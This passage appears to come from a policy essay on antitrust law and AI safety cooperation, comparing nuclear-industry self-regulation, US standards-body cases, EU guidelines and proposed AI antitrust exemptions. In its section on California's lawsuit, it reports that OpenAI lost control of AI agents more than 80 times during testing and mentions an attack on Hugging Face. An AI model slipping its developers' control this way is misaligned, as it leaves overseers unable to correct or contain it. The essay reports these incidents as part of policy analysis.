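The White House Accord could have the same weakness, because a developer with modest aims could pass an audit of its own controls. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, had a legal limit to measure against.

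### Private marks for nuclear plants

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, each company's future depended on the others, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and gives it a confidential mark. In Rees's account, INPO's president read out the marks at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among his peers while they learned of it. Many of those peers cared a great deal, since one badly run plant endangered all their businesses.

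INPO increases the pressure on a company in stages. When inspectors find a large enough gap, they write it up as an area for improvement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO then checks whether the company has fixed the problem. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that if the company still doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last step is suspension from membership, which INPO had never used.

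Suspension would be serious because it would make insurance harder to get. Companies insured by the industry's mutual insurer have authorised it to read INPO's reports on them, and it checks those reports for anything that could affect their cover. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers also refer to INPO's standards when setting premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind all this with the power to shut a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the threat of embarrassment was not enough until the Commission acted. Rees describes how INPO had pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, without much success. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's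 top executives soon left.

The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent of capacity and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and it is unclear from them how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator was a member, which leaves no comparison group, and government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. INPO also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor.

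INPO resembles a cartel's monitor in several ways. Company executives make up its board, it gathers confidential data, and its members meet privately to discuss how others have performed. But a poorly rated company had to repair its plant, and nobody asked it to sell less electricity. Members also agree not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage, and they treat some data on costs and power marketing as too sensitive to share. Output rose by a large amount, whereas one would expect a cartel to reduce it.

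The nuclear industry was easier to organise than the chemical industry because, as King and Lenox point out, it had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Commission could punish a company that took advantage of the others. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's broader conclusion that effective programmes draw on the coercive power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

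### Does INPO's success count against publication?

An engineer may speak more freely about a mistake when the conversation is confidential, and a company may accept a much harsher assessment if only its peers will read it. The Commission's chair told Camacho that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the Commission's own.

But INPO's reports were never completely private, because the Commission's resident inspectors and the insurer could read them. If INPO learned of a defect that federal rules required a company to report, it had to make sure someone reported it. The Commission also carried out its own inspections and published companies' reports of accidents and malfunctions.

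But secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Commission sometimes dropped a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, it dropped a notice that staff were drafting about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The plants still got the warning they needed, but through a confidential INPO report instead of a notice the Commission would have published.

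This happened about 12 times in two years, while the Commission issued about 180 notices. The public therefore missed roughly one notice in sixteen, although much of the underlying information was available elsewhere. GAO recommended that the Commission publish its notices even when INPO had sent out the same information.

INPO's experience is therefore a good argument for keeping interviews and early drafts confidential, but a weak one for keeping an investigation's results secret. AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities did in the 1980s, and no American regulator has inspectors stationed inside each of them with the power to stop a training run. If the results aren't published, there may be nobody outside the agreement who knows that a correction is needed.

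By default, the monitor could publish what the developer did, how serious it was and whether the developer has fixed the problem. It could delay publishing details that would help an attacker and withhold the names of employees who spoke to it. A small mistake that the developer reports and repairs promptly might only be counted in an annual total. That would preserve some of the candour that INPO valued while letting outsiders see whether the monitor ever finds anything.

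### The accused company's right to reply

If an agreement lets companies expel or boycott another company, they can also use it to get rid of a competitor. The US Supreme Court dealt with this danger in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963).

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that were not members of the New York Stock Exchange. They depended on private telephone lines to member firms for quick access to prices and trading partners. The Exchange had temporarily approved the lines. In February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them, and then refused to tell him why.

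The Court said that if rivals had done this in an ordinary industry, it would have been an illegal boycott. Federal law required the Exchange to police its members, and that duty could sometimes justify cutting off an outsider. But the Exchange could have done its duty just as well if it had told Silver what he was accused of and let him answer, so it lost its protection from antitrust law.

The Court's reasoning applies to more than telephone lines. An exchange that has to give its reasons will find it harder to act to stifle competition, and a hearing leaves a record that a judge can examine later. The accused may also be able to clear up a mistake. In 1985 the Court said that in an industry without such a law, the lack of a hearing does not automatically make an expulsion illegal. Even there, a fair procedure is useful evidence that the group acted for a proper reason.

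An AI developer accused of a hidden training run might be able to show that the suspicious computing was ordinary work for customers. But a hearing takes time, and the delay would help a developer that is cheating, so the monitor could order a temporary halt first and hear the developer's answer within a week or two. Because rivals would profit from a finding of guilt, people with no stake in the developer's business should make the final decision and give their reasons.

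### What happens when an AI developer breaks its word

For most voluntary promises, including the White House Accord, which has no legal force, the main penalty for a breach is damage to the developer's reputation. Staff, investors and business customers may think less of the developer, but only if they learn of the breach and care about it. The public may also blame the whole industry, as the chemical companies discovered. That gives careful developers a reason to pressure a careless one, but it also means the careless one bears only part of the damage.

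A developer can avoid even this by changing the promise before breaking it. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

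The risk of pausing alone is a serious argument for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. But if Anthropic carried on in circumstances where the old text required a pause, a monitor comparing its conduct with the current text would find no deviation to correct.

A shared commitment could allow revisions and still prevent a developer from escaping it at the last moment. For example, a company might have to announce any weakening six months in advance and explain it publicly, and the old rule would still apply to models already in training. Rivals would have time to respond, and the company couldn't rewrite the rule after seeing that a model was about to fail it.

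Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing has a different answer to danger. It works in five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

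In this scheme, one developer's problem leads the others to be more careful. The scheme also makes the first developer less afraid to report a failed test, because its rivals won't get ahead while it pauses. Like any joint pause, though, it can delay a developer whose own model is safe.

A developer deviates from its commitments if it hides a failed test or refuses to pause after one. The failure itself isn't a deviation, since a developer can keep every promise and still build a model that turns out to be dangerous. Correcting a deviation takes something beyond the test, such as public pressure, a contract or a law.

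### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. In August, a group of state attorneys general had publicly demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta's office had followed with a subpoena in October.

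In the suit, California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair competition, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing. It also alleges that unsafe testing made the company a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

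Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices may matter more than the penalties.

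None of this money would compensate rivals for lost sales, and an effective order would protect people who have never dealt with OpenAI. The suit therefore looks like a protective correction, if the state can prove its case.

It also shows that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about safety deceptive, and the Florida Attorney General had already announced a suit accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Unfortunately, this means a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The nuisance claim doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the danger and not on what OpenAI said.

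The lawsuit could also discourage candour. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Other developers may conclude that recording fewer incidents is safer. Courts and prosecutors could counter this by treating a company much more leniently if it reports a problem promptly, and much more harshly if it hides one.

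### When the punishment endangers the public

If the other developers punish a breach by abandoning the agreement, as players do in the simplest repeated games, they may harm the public far more than the breach did.

Suppose four developers have agreed to test their models, and each one that skips testing exposes the public to 10 units of expected harm a month. One developer skips testing for three months before the monitor finds out, which adds up to 30 units. If that developer then has to withdraw the model and test it, the total stays at 30. If all four instead abandon testing for six months, they add another 240 units, for a total of 270.

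The threat of collapse might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough cheating. In this example it would have to make breaches at least nine times rarer, such as by cutting the yearly chance of a breach from 9 per cent, when only the cheat is punished, to 1 per cent or less. The threat compares even less well if the monitor can make mistakes, because a false accusation could cause a general collapse and 240 units of harm although nobody cheated, whereas punishing only the accused developer would delay its customers for a while.

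The threat to abandon testing may not be believable either. Developers that think untested models are dangerous would not want to release their own just to punish a rival. But if they care mostly about keeping up, they may abandon testing whether or not it works as a punishment. Anthropic's condition about its lead carries a similar risk, since one developer's lack of restraint becomes a reason for another to carry on.

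A better response would be to keep the untested model off the market while the other developers continue testing. A court or regulator could order this, or cloud companies could refuse to run the model. This requires someone with the power to act, so private agreements without such backing often fall back on retaliation.

If no one has that power, the developers can still respond to a breach by suspending only the part of the agreement that restrains competition. Suppose they have promised both to test their models and to wait until an agreed date before releasing them. If one of them breaks the agreement, the others could release any model that had passed its tests without waiting for the date. The cheat would lose much of its advantage, customers would get the models sooner, and the public would keep the protection of the tests. This response isn't available if the agreement consists only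 of a pace limit, because relaxing the limit would give up whatever safety it provided.

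## Whether outsiders can enter, comply and compete

A safety scheme can protect the public from its members' models and still treat other developers unfairly. Suppose a newcomer builds a model as safe as any member's. If the newcomer can take the members' test on the same terms and then sell its model, the scheme hasn't harmed it. If it can't, customers lose a safe alternative and the members keep business the newcomer might have won.

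How a scheme treats a newcomer that passes its safety test is a fairly good clue to the scheme's purpose. A safety body has no reason to object to such a newcomer, but a cartel does, because a safe rival takes customers from its members just as a reckless one would.

Members could exclude outsiders by writing the standard around their own methods, making compliance so expensive that only large companies can afford it, or controlling the people who decide who passes. The main American cases on this kind of exclusion concern gas burners, boiler parts and the pipes that carry electrical wires.

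### A seal, a letter and a packed meeting

Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners in its own laboratories and gave those that passed a seal of approval, without which a burner is hard to sell. The Association refused to approve Radiant's burner. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests followed no valid, fixed standard and that makers of competing burners sat on the committee that awarded the seal. It also alleged that two gas companies in the Association refused to supply gas for its burners, which are useless without it.

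The lower courts dismissed the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), holding that Radiant's allegations, if proved, would show a violation of the Sherman Act. The Court did not decide whether the burner was safe or whether anyone had rigged the tests.

Hydrolevel made a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, to keep the boiler from overheating or exploding. Its version had a time delay. In early 1971 the company won a large customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which 46 states had adopted.

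James and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a question to the society about time delays, wording it to get an unfavourable answer. The chairman then wrote the answer himself, and a society employee signed it without checking. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

The code required only that the fuel stop by the time the water fell to a certain level. The appeals court pointed out that a device with a delay could meet that requirement if the installer placed it high enough. The letter had in effect turned a rule about results into a rule about design that excluded the newcomer.

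When Hydrolevel complained, the society conceded that the code did not ban time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. The society later investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

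In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even if it had neither approved their conduct nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that a more lenient rule would reward the society for not finding out what they were doing. Justice Powell objected that one fraudulent answer, among 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the society's boiler code, had exposed a nonprofit to crippling damages. A small AI evaluator might share his worry. But the majority noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable safety grounds.

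Electrical Contractor reports that many standards bodies then tightened their procedures. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, now has the whole committee vote on formal interpretations. But a vote helps only if the voters are fairly independent, as the association had found in 1980.

That year its members had to decide whether the National Electrical Code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Almost all conduit was steel. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, met with others in the steel business, and together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube's recruits included the wife of a sales director. The steel group paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, and used walkie-talkies and hand signals at the meeting to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke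 to explain their opposition. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

The manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, before tripling. The award covered only the market harm from being excluded from the code, not the harm from governments adopting the code as law. The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury still found that the company had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade.

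In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube argued that it deserved the immunity companies have when they lobby the government, because so many governments turned the code into law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was private and people with a financial interest in the result had helped to decide it. The Court did not rule on whether Allied Tube had violated the Sherman Act, but it warned that following an association's rules is no defence if those rules fail to stop members with a financial interest from biasing a standard.

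Of the three cases, Allied Tube's is the closest to the argument over AI. Its executives could have sincerely believed there was a danger, had some evidence for it, and still used it to keep out a competitor.

### What the EU asks of a standard

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines, whose rules on information exchange apply here too, include a chapter on sustainability agreements, covering aims from reducing pollution to upholding human rights. Colangelo (2024) explains in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* that companies cannot escape competition law just by citing such an aim. But competitors who write a shared sustainability standard get a "soft safe harbour", a presumption that the standard doesn't appreciably restrict competition, if they meet all six conditions that Little, Berg and colleagues (2023) list in *The European Commission's new Guidelines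 on Sustainability Agreements*. It is uncertain whether AI safety would count as sustainability, so the right-hand column only shows what similar conditions would mean for AI.

| EU condition | What it would mean for an AI safety standard |
|---|---|
| Open development, in which all interested competitors can take part | Smaller and foreign developers help to write the test |
| Voluntary adoption | A developer may sell its model without a certificate |
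| Freedom to exceed the standard | A developer may run extra tests and advertise the results |
| No exchange of commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs | Members do not discuss release dates |
| Effective and equal access to the result | Latecomers can take the test on the founders' terms |
| No significant rise in price or fall in quality, or else a combined share of at most 20 per cent in every affected market | The largest developers would have to rely on the effects on price and quality, because together they almost certainly exceed 20 per cent |

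Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) points out that members can bind themselves to the standard as a minimum, even though joining is voluntary, so a monitor could hold them to it. A standard outside the safe harbour may also be lawful, but its effects on competition then need a fuller assessment.

Little and colleagues complain that the Commission never says when a price increase becomes "significant". This matters for AI because testing costs money and large developers could not rely on the 20 per cent alternative. A limit on pace would face a more basic problem, because an agreement that reduces the output of products doesn't qualify for treatment as a standard at all, according to a comparison by the law firm Linklaters published by Conventus Law.

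Steptoe's *Sustainability corporation among competitors and competition rules* lists "a mechanism or a monitoring system" to ensure that companies met the standard they had adopted as one of the seven conditions in the 2022 draft. The final text drops this requirement. Little and colleagues, who are lawyers, think the deletion gives companies more legal certainty, but the Commission did not give this as a reason.

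The change makes sense in competition terms because a recycling standard doesn't restrict competition just because nobody checks whether companies follow it, though it may do little for the environment. Linklaters adds that monitoring still counts when authorities assess whether an agreement really pursues a sustainability objective. A monitor can therefore help to show that the companies mean what they promise.

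### The planned AI standards body

In September 2026, Business Today relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on an industry standards body for AI. Altman reportedly told OpenAI employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the wider campaign for an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express reports that he wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission raised a similar concern about barriers to entry.

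Gomez has an interest here, since Cohere competes with these companies and might profit from lighter rules, but his concern is still reasonable. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also gains influence over whether and when a rival's model can clear it. This could happen without bad intent. Engineers who write a test will naturally think of the safeguards they already use, so a newcomer with a different method may fail the test even though its model is just as safe.

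The American cases suggest some rules for such a body. The standard should specify the result, such as a model that doesn't help users make biological weapons, and accept any method that achieves it. A developer's employees should not interpret the standard when a rival's model is at stake, or answer their own company's questions about it. No group of developers should be able to win a vote by paying for extra members. Smaller developers, independent researchers and people exposed to the risks should have enough votes to block a rule that helps only the founders.

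A developer also needs an answer within a reasonable time. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and if the founding companies have booked most of them, a newcomer could wait months for a test. It would be hard to prove that a delay was deliberate. In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute*, a U.S. Court of Appeals case, a maker of oil well equipment said the Institute had kept it out of the market by delaying certification. The manufacturer had evidence that the Institute had no basis for doubting its equipment, but the trial judge ruled that this wasn't enough to show a conspiracy. A published deadline, with a right to use another qualified evaluator if the deadline was missed, would protect newcomers better than a lawsuit.

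### The cost of an audit

Audits can favour large developers even if everyone pays the same price. Suppose a full safety audit costs $2 million. That is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one with $20 million. The large developer might therefore welcome an expensive requirement even if its engineers thought it unnecessary.

Scaling audit requirements to a model's danger would be better than exempting small companies, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Suppose 20 small developers each run a $50,000 screening test, and only the two whose models show a dangerous ability need the full $2 million audit. Together they would spend $5 million, instead of the $40 million needed to audit all 20. This works only if the screening test rarely misses a dangerous model and the threshold for a full audit isn't set by companies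 that would profit from moving it. A fund with member contributions proportional to revenue could pay for the two full audits, much as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat.

Open-weight developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Besides facing the cost of compliance, they cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back after finding a fault. If a standard required every developer to monitor its users, no developer could comply for an open-weight model, however harmless the model was.

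But openness can also add danger, because a user who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. A fair test would measure what an open model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. If the model still can't help with a serious attack, the developer should pass without having to monitor its users. If it can, refusing a certificate is protective, even though the refusal also benefits companies that keep their weights secret.

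### Who gets access to Mythos

Anthropic's Project Glasswing raises the question of exclusion in another form. Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could carry out a cyberattack by itself. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security company CrowdStrike. The companies could use it only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and would share what they learned.

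Madhavi Singh, writing in the online magazine ProMarket in April 2026, argues that the consortium favours its members. Google could repair its browser while it left waiting competitors, whose products might be more exposed when Anthropic released the model to everyone. The consortium included CrowdStrike but not smaller security companies, OpenAI, Meta or Oracle. It was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure. Singh thinks a court might treat the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

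One reply is that limiting access was the protection, because it gave companies time to make repairs before attackers could use the model. Singh accepts that the security risks are undeniable, but she recalls that OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and that little harm followed its release. Another reply is that American law generally lets a company choose its customers, so the members' access to Mythos doesn't by itself prove that they agreed to keep rivals out.

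Mythos may be too dangerous to share with most companies, but that doesn't justify withholding fixes for the flaws it finds. If Google finds a flaw in software that its competitors also use, it can tell the software's maintainers, and everyone becomes safer. A small browser company could send its code to Anthropic or another trusted tester and get back a list of flaws without using the model itself. That would give it most of the protection Google has, with much less risk of the model leaking.

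Singh suggests asking the Justice Department to review the arrangement, including how long the exclusivity lasts and whether members use the model only for security. She also worries that the members' best practices could become an industry standard that keeps others out. Published admission criteria would address part of her complaint. An applicant might have to show that many people depend on its software and that it can keep the model secure. A company that met both requirements should get in even if it competes with a member. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic excluded a company as a security risk or as a rival.

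### When the most dangerous developer stays outside

Voluntary membership protects newcomers, but it also lets a reckless developer stay out. Suppose four developers each expose the public to 10 units of expected harm and a fifth exposes it to 30, for a total of 70. If the four join a scheme that cuts their harm to 2 units each and the fifth carries on as before, the total falls to 38, so the scheme is still well worth having.

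If the scheme slows its members, however, their customers may switch to the fifth developer, which could then grow faster and take more risks. If the harm it causes rose above 62, the public would be worse off than with no scheme. A pace limit makes this more likely than a cheap safety duty does, because it gives customers more reason to leave.

Making membership easier wouldn't necessarily help. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had almost no sanctions, attracted companies that polluted more than expected. A reckless AI developer might likewise join a lenient scheme for the good publicity and stay out of a strict one.

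The members will be tempted to force the fifth developer to comply, for example by getting the large cloud companies to agree not to rent it chips. That could prevent a lot of harm, but it would resemble the refusal to supply gas for Radiant's burners. The cloud companies include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models themselves or have large stakes in companies that do. They could later use the same agreement against a safe newcomer.

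Courts and regulators in the US and EU are wary of such pressure. In *Allied Tube*, the US Supreme Court noted that competitors who jointly enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than those who merely agree on one. According to Linklaters, the European Commission considers that an agreement to pressure competitors into withdrawing products that don't meet a sustainability standard inherently restricts competition.

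Without coercion, the scheme can still offer its test to developers that don't want to join, and publish which of them passed, failed or refused to take it. Each cloud company, insurer or business customer could then decide independently whether to deal with the fifth developer. Their decisions should depend on how dangerous the model is, not on whether its developer is a member, so that a safe outsider keeps its access to chips and customers.

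A developer with its own data centres and plenty of money could ignore all of this. Only a public authority with the power to impose the test on every developer could stop it.

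## Government supervision and antitrust exemptions

A public authority can impose a test on every developer and can also supervise an agreement that developers have made among themselves. Supervision matters most when the developers want an antitrust exemption (also called a waiver in the AI debate), a legal provision that shields defined conduct from antitrust liability. An exemption prevents customers from challenging the agreement in court, so somebody else has to make sure the agreement doesn't harm them.

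### What counts as active supervision

American courts have worked out what counts as adequate supervision in cases about state governments. In the 1970s, California made wine producers and wholesalers file their prices with the state, and no wholesaler could sell for less. The state accused the wholesaler Midcal Aluminum of selling 27 cases of wine below the filed price. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that a state can shelter private conduct from federal antitrust law only if it clearly states a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the private parties do. California had a clear policy, but it enforced whatever prices the wine trade chose without checking whether they were reasonable, which the Court called a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

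The Court added detail in a case about teeth. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the North Carolina board that licensed dentists. When salons and other businesses began whitening teeth, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners or their suppliers to stop. It was a state agency, but the Court held in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that a board under the control of competitors needs supervision just as a private association does. The supervisor has to meet four requirements:

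- It reviews the substance of a decision as well as the procedure.
- It can veto or change the decision.
- It actually decides, because a power that nobody uses is not enough.
- It does not compete in the market itself.

Active supervision, in short, is review by a public authority that can approve, change or veto what a private body decides.

This doctrine protects only conduct that a state has authorised. If California passed a law letting developers agree on a release condition, and a state official reviewed each decision, the developers might be able to rely on the doctrine. A federal official's approval would not protect them in the same way, because only Congress can exempt conduct from the Sherman Act.

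In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought up surplus gasoline in the Midwest to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval from officials would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to get approval and they had not used it.

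The White House Accord is this kind of encouragement. The President signed it and his SI Force set a deadline for hiring auditors, but neither step gives an official the power to change or veto a joint decision by the developers. An official who only encourages an agreement also has little reason to study its details, unlike one with veto power, who has to read it and can share the blame for it.

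### Brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission

American securities brokers have worked under a supervised private regulator for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body whose members are brokerage firms, writes rules, inspects members and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also amend existing rules, overturn a penalty against a member, and suspend or revoke FINRA's registration.

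Whether antitrust law applies can depend on these powers. The SEC had no power to review the New York Stock Exchange's decision to cut off Harold Silver's telephone lines, which was one reason the Exchange lost that case. Twelve years later, the Exchange won *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), even though its members had fixed the commissions they charged customers, which looks much worse. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply because Congress had given the SEC direct authority over commissions and the SEC had actively used it.

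The SEC had already abolished fixed commissions in May 1975. But it had had the power to do so since 1934, and its supervision made the price fixing lawful in the meantime, so investors paid fixed commissions for 41 years.

The system also failed to detect a problem on the Nasdaq market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many popular shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its market. Outsiders found the pattern by studying price data, which suggests that a developers' association would need to publish its findings even if a government agency supervised it.

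### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate in a national emergency or to prepare for one. The companies cannot begin by themselves. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The President, or an official with delegated authority, finds a possible direct threat to national defence and invites companies to draft an agreement.
2. A government official chairs the drafting meetings, and the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) send representatives. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead. Outsiders can submit their views and can usually attend, unless the subject is confidential.
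3. The chair sends a verbatim transcript to both antitrust authorities.
4. The agreement takes effect only if the sponsoring official certifies that it is necessary and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
5. The companies keep records of how they carry it out. Officials monitor them and can change or end the agreement, which expires after five years in any case.

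In return, the companies get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under state law. A company has to prove that it followed the rules and that the agreement covered what it did. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

A cartel would struggle to operate under these conditions, because a government official chairs the meetings and a transcript goes to the people who might prosecute it. But the procedure can be slow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an agreement under section 708 on making and distributing medical supplies took effect in August 2020, about five months after the President declared a national emergency.

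"National defence" in the Act includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a joint response to AI-driven cyberattacks might qualify. A general slowdown would be harder to fit within that definition, and no court has considered the question. If the government accepted a slowdown, the transcripts would show whether the developers had discussed safeguards or customers.

### The case for an AI exemption

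In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported. By 7 October, according to Koenig, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This may have been an expansion of Amodei's request or a separate one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse.

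Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a detailed case for legal protection. Its authors are advocates who drafted their own proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill they support. They argue that developers need to coordinate, that fear of antitrust law deters them from doing so, and that the existing ways to reduce this fear are too slow or too narrow.

The need to coordinate is clearest with distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of another company's model. According to Just Security, Chinese labs have used deceptive methods to distill American models on an industrial scale. Each American company sees only part of the evidence, such as a group of suspicious accounts or the networks they came from. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months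 to 4–6 months. Companies could slow distillation by giving new models only to trusted customers at first, but every company with a comparable model would have to do the same, because the Chinese labs need access to only one.

Government testing creates a similar problem. An executive order calls for developers to allow 30 days of review before a release. Several might be willing to allow 90, but none wants to do so alone.

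Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, according to Mondaq. That is a fair answer for faults in a company's own model, but it doesn't help a company that holds only a third of the evidence about an attack. A better reply on longer testing is that if the law required 90 days from everyone, no developer would need a promise from its rivals. The premise that companies need to coordinate is therefore strong for information that only they hold. For a slowdown, it depends on the government being unwilling or unable to set the rule itself.

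The Forum's director testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. He thinks this may have been because they feared regulators.

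OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver. His statement suggests that antitrust law prevents less than the companies sometimes imply, but he was describing conversations about safety, so it does not show that they would have felt equally free to agree on a slower pace. Most of the evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation comes from companies and their association, which would prefer to blame the law for a failure to cooperate. Just Security calls antitrust fear a central factor but accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

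Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has tried to reassure AI developers about ordinary safety work, saying that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could keep out new competitors. He said this was his personal opinion.

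Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to write an exemption narrowly, but it does not show that companies have nothing to fear, and it could itself alarm a cautious company lawyer. Woodward's offer doesn't remove the risk either, because he cannot stop a customer from suing. The subscribers' class action, which followed Amodei's essay within a week, is probably the best evidence that the fear is reasonable, whether or not the plaintiffs win.

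### Business review letters and joint research

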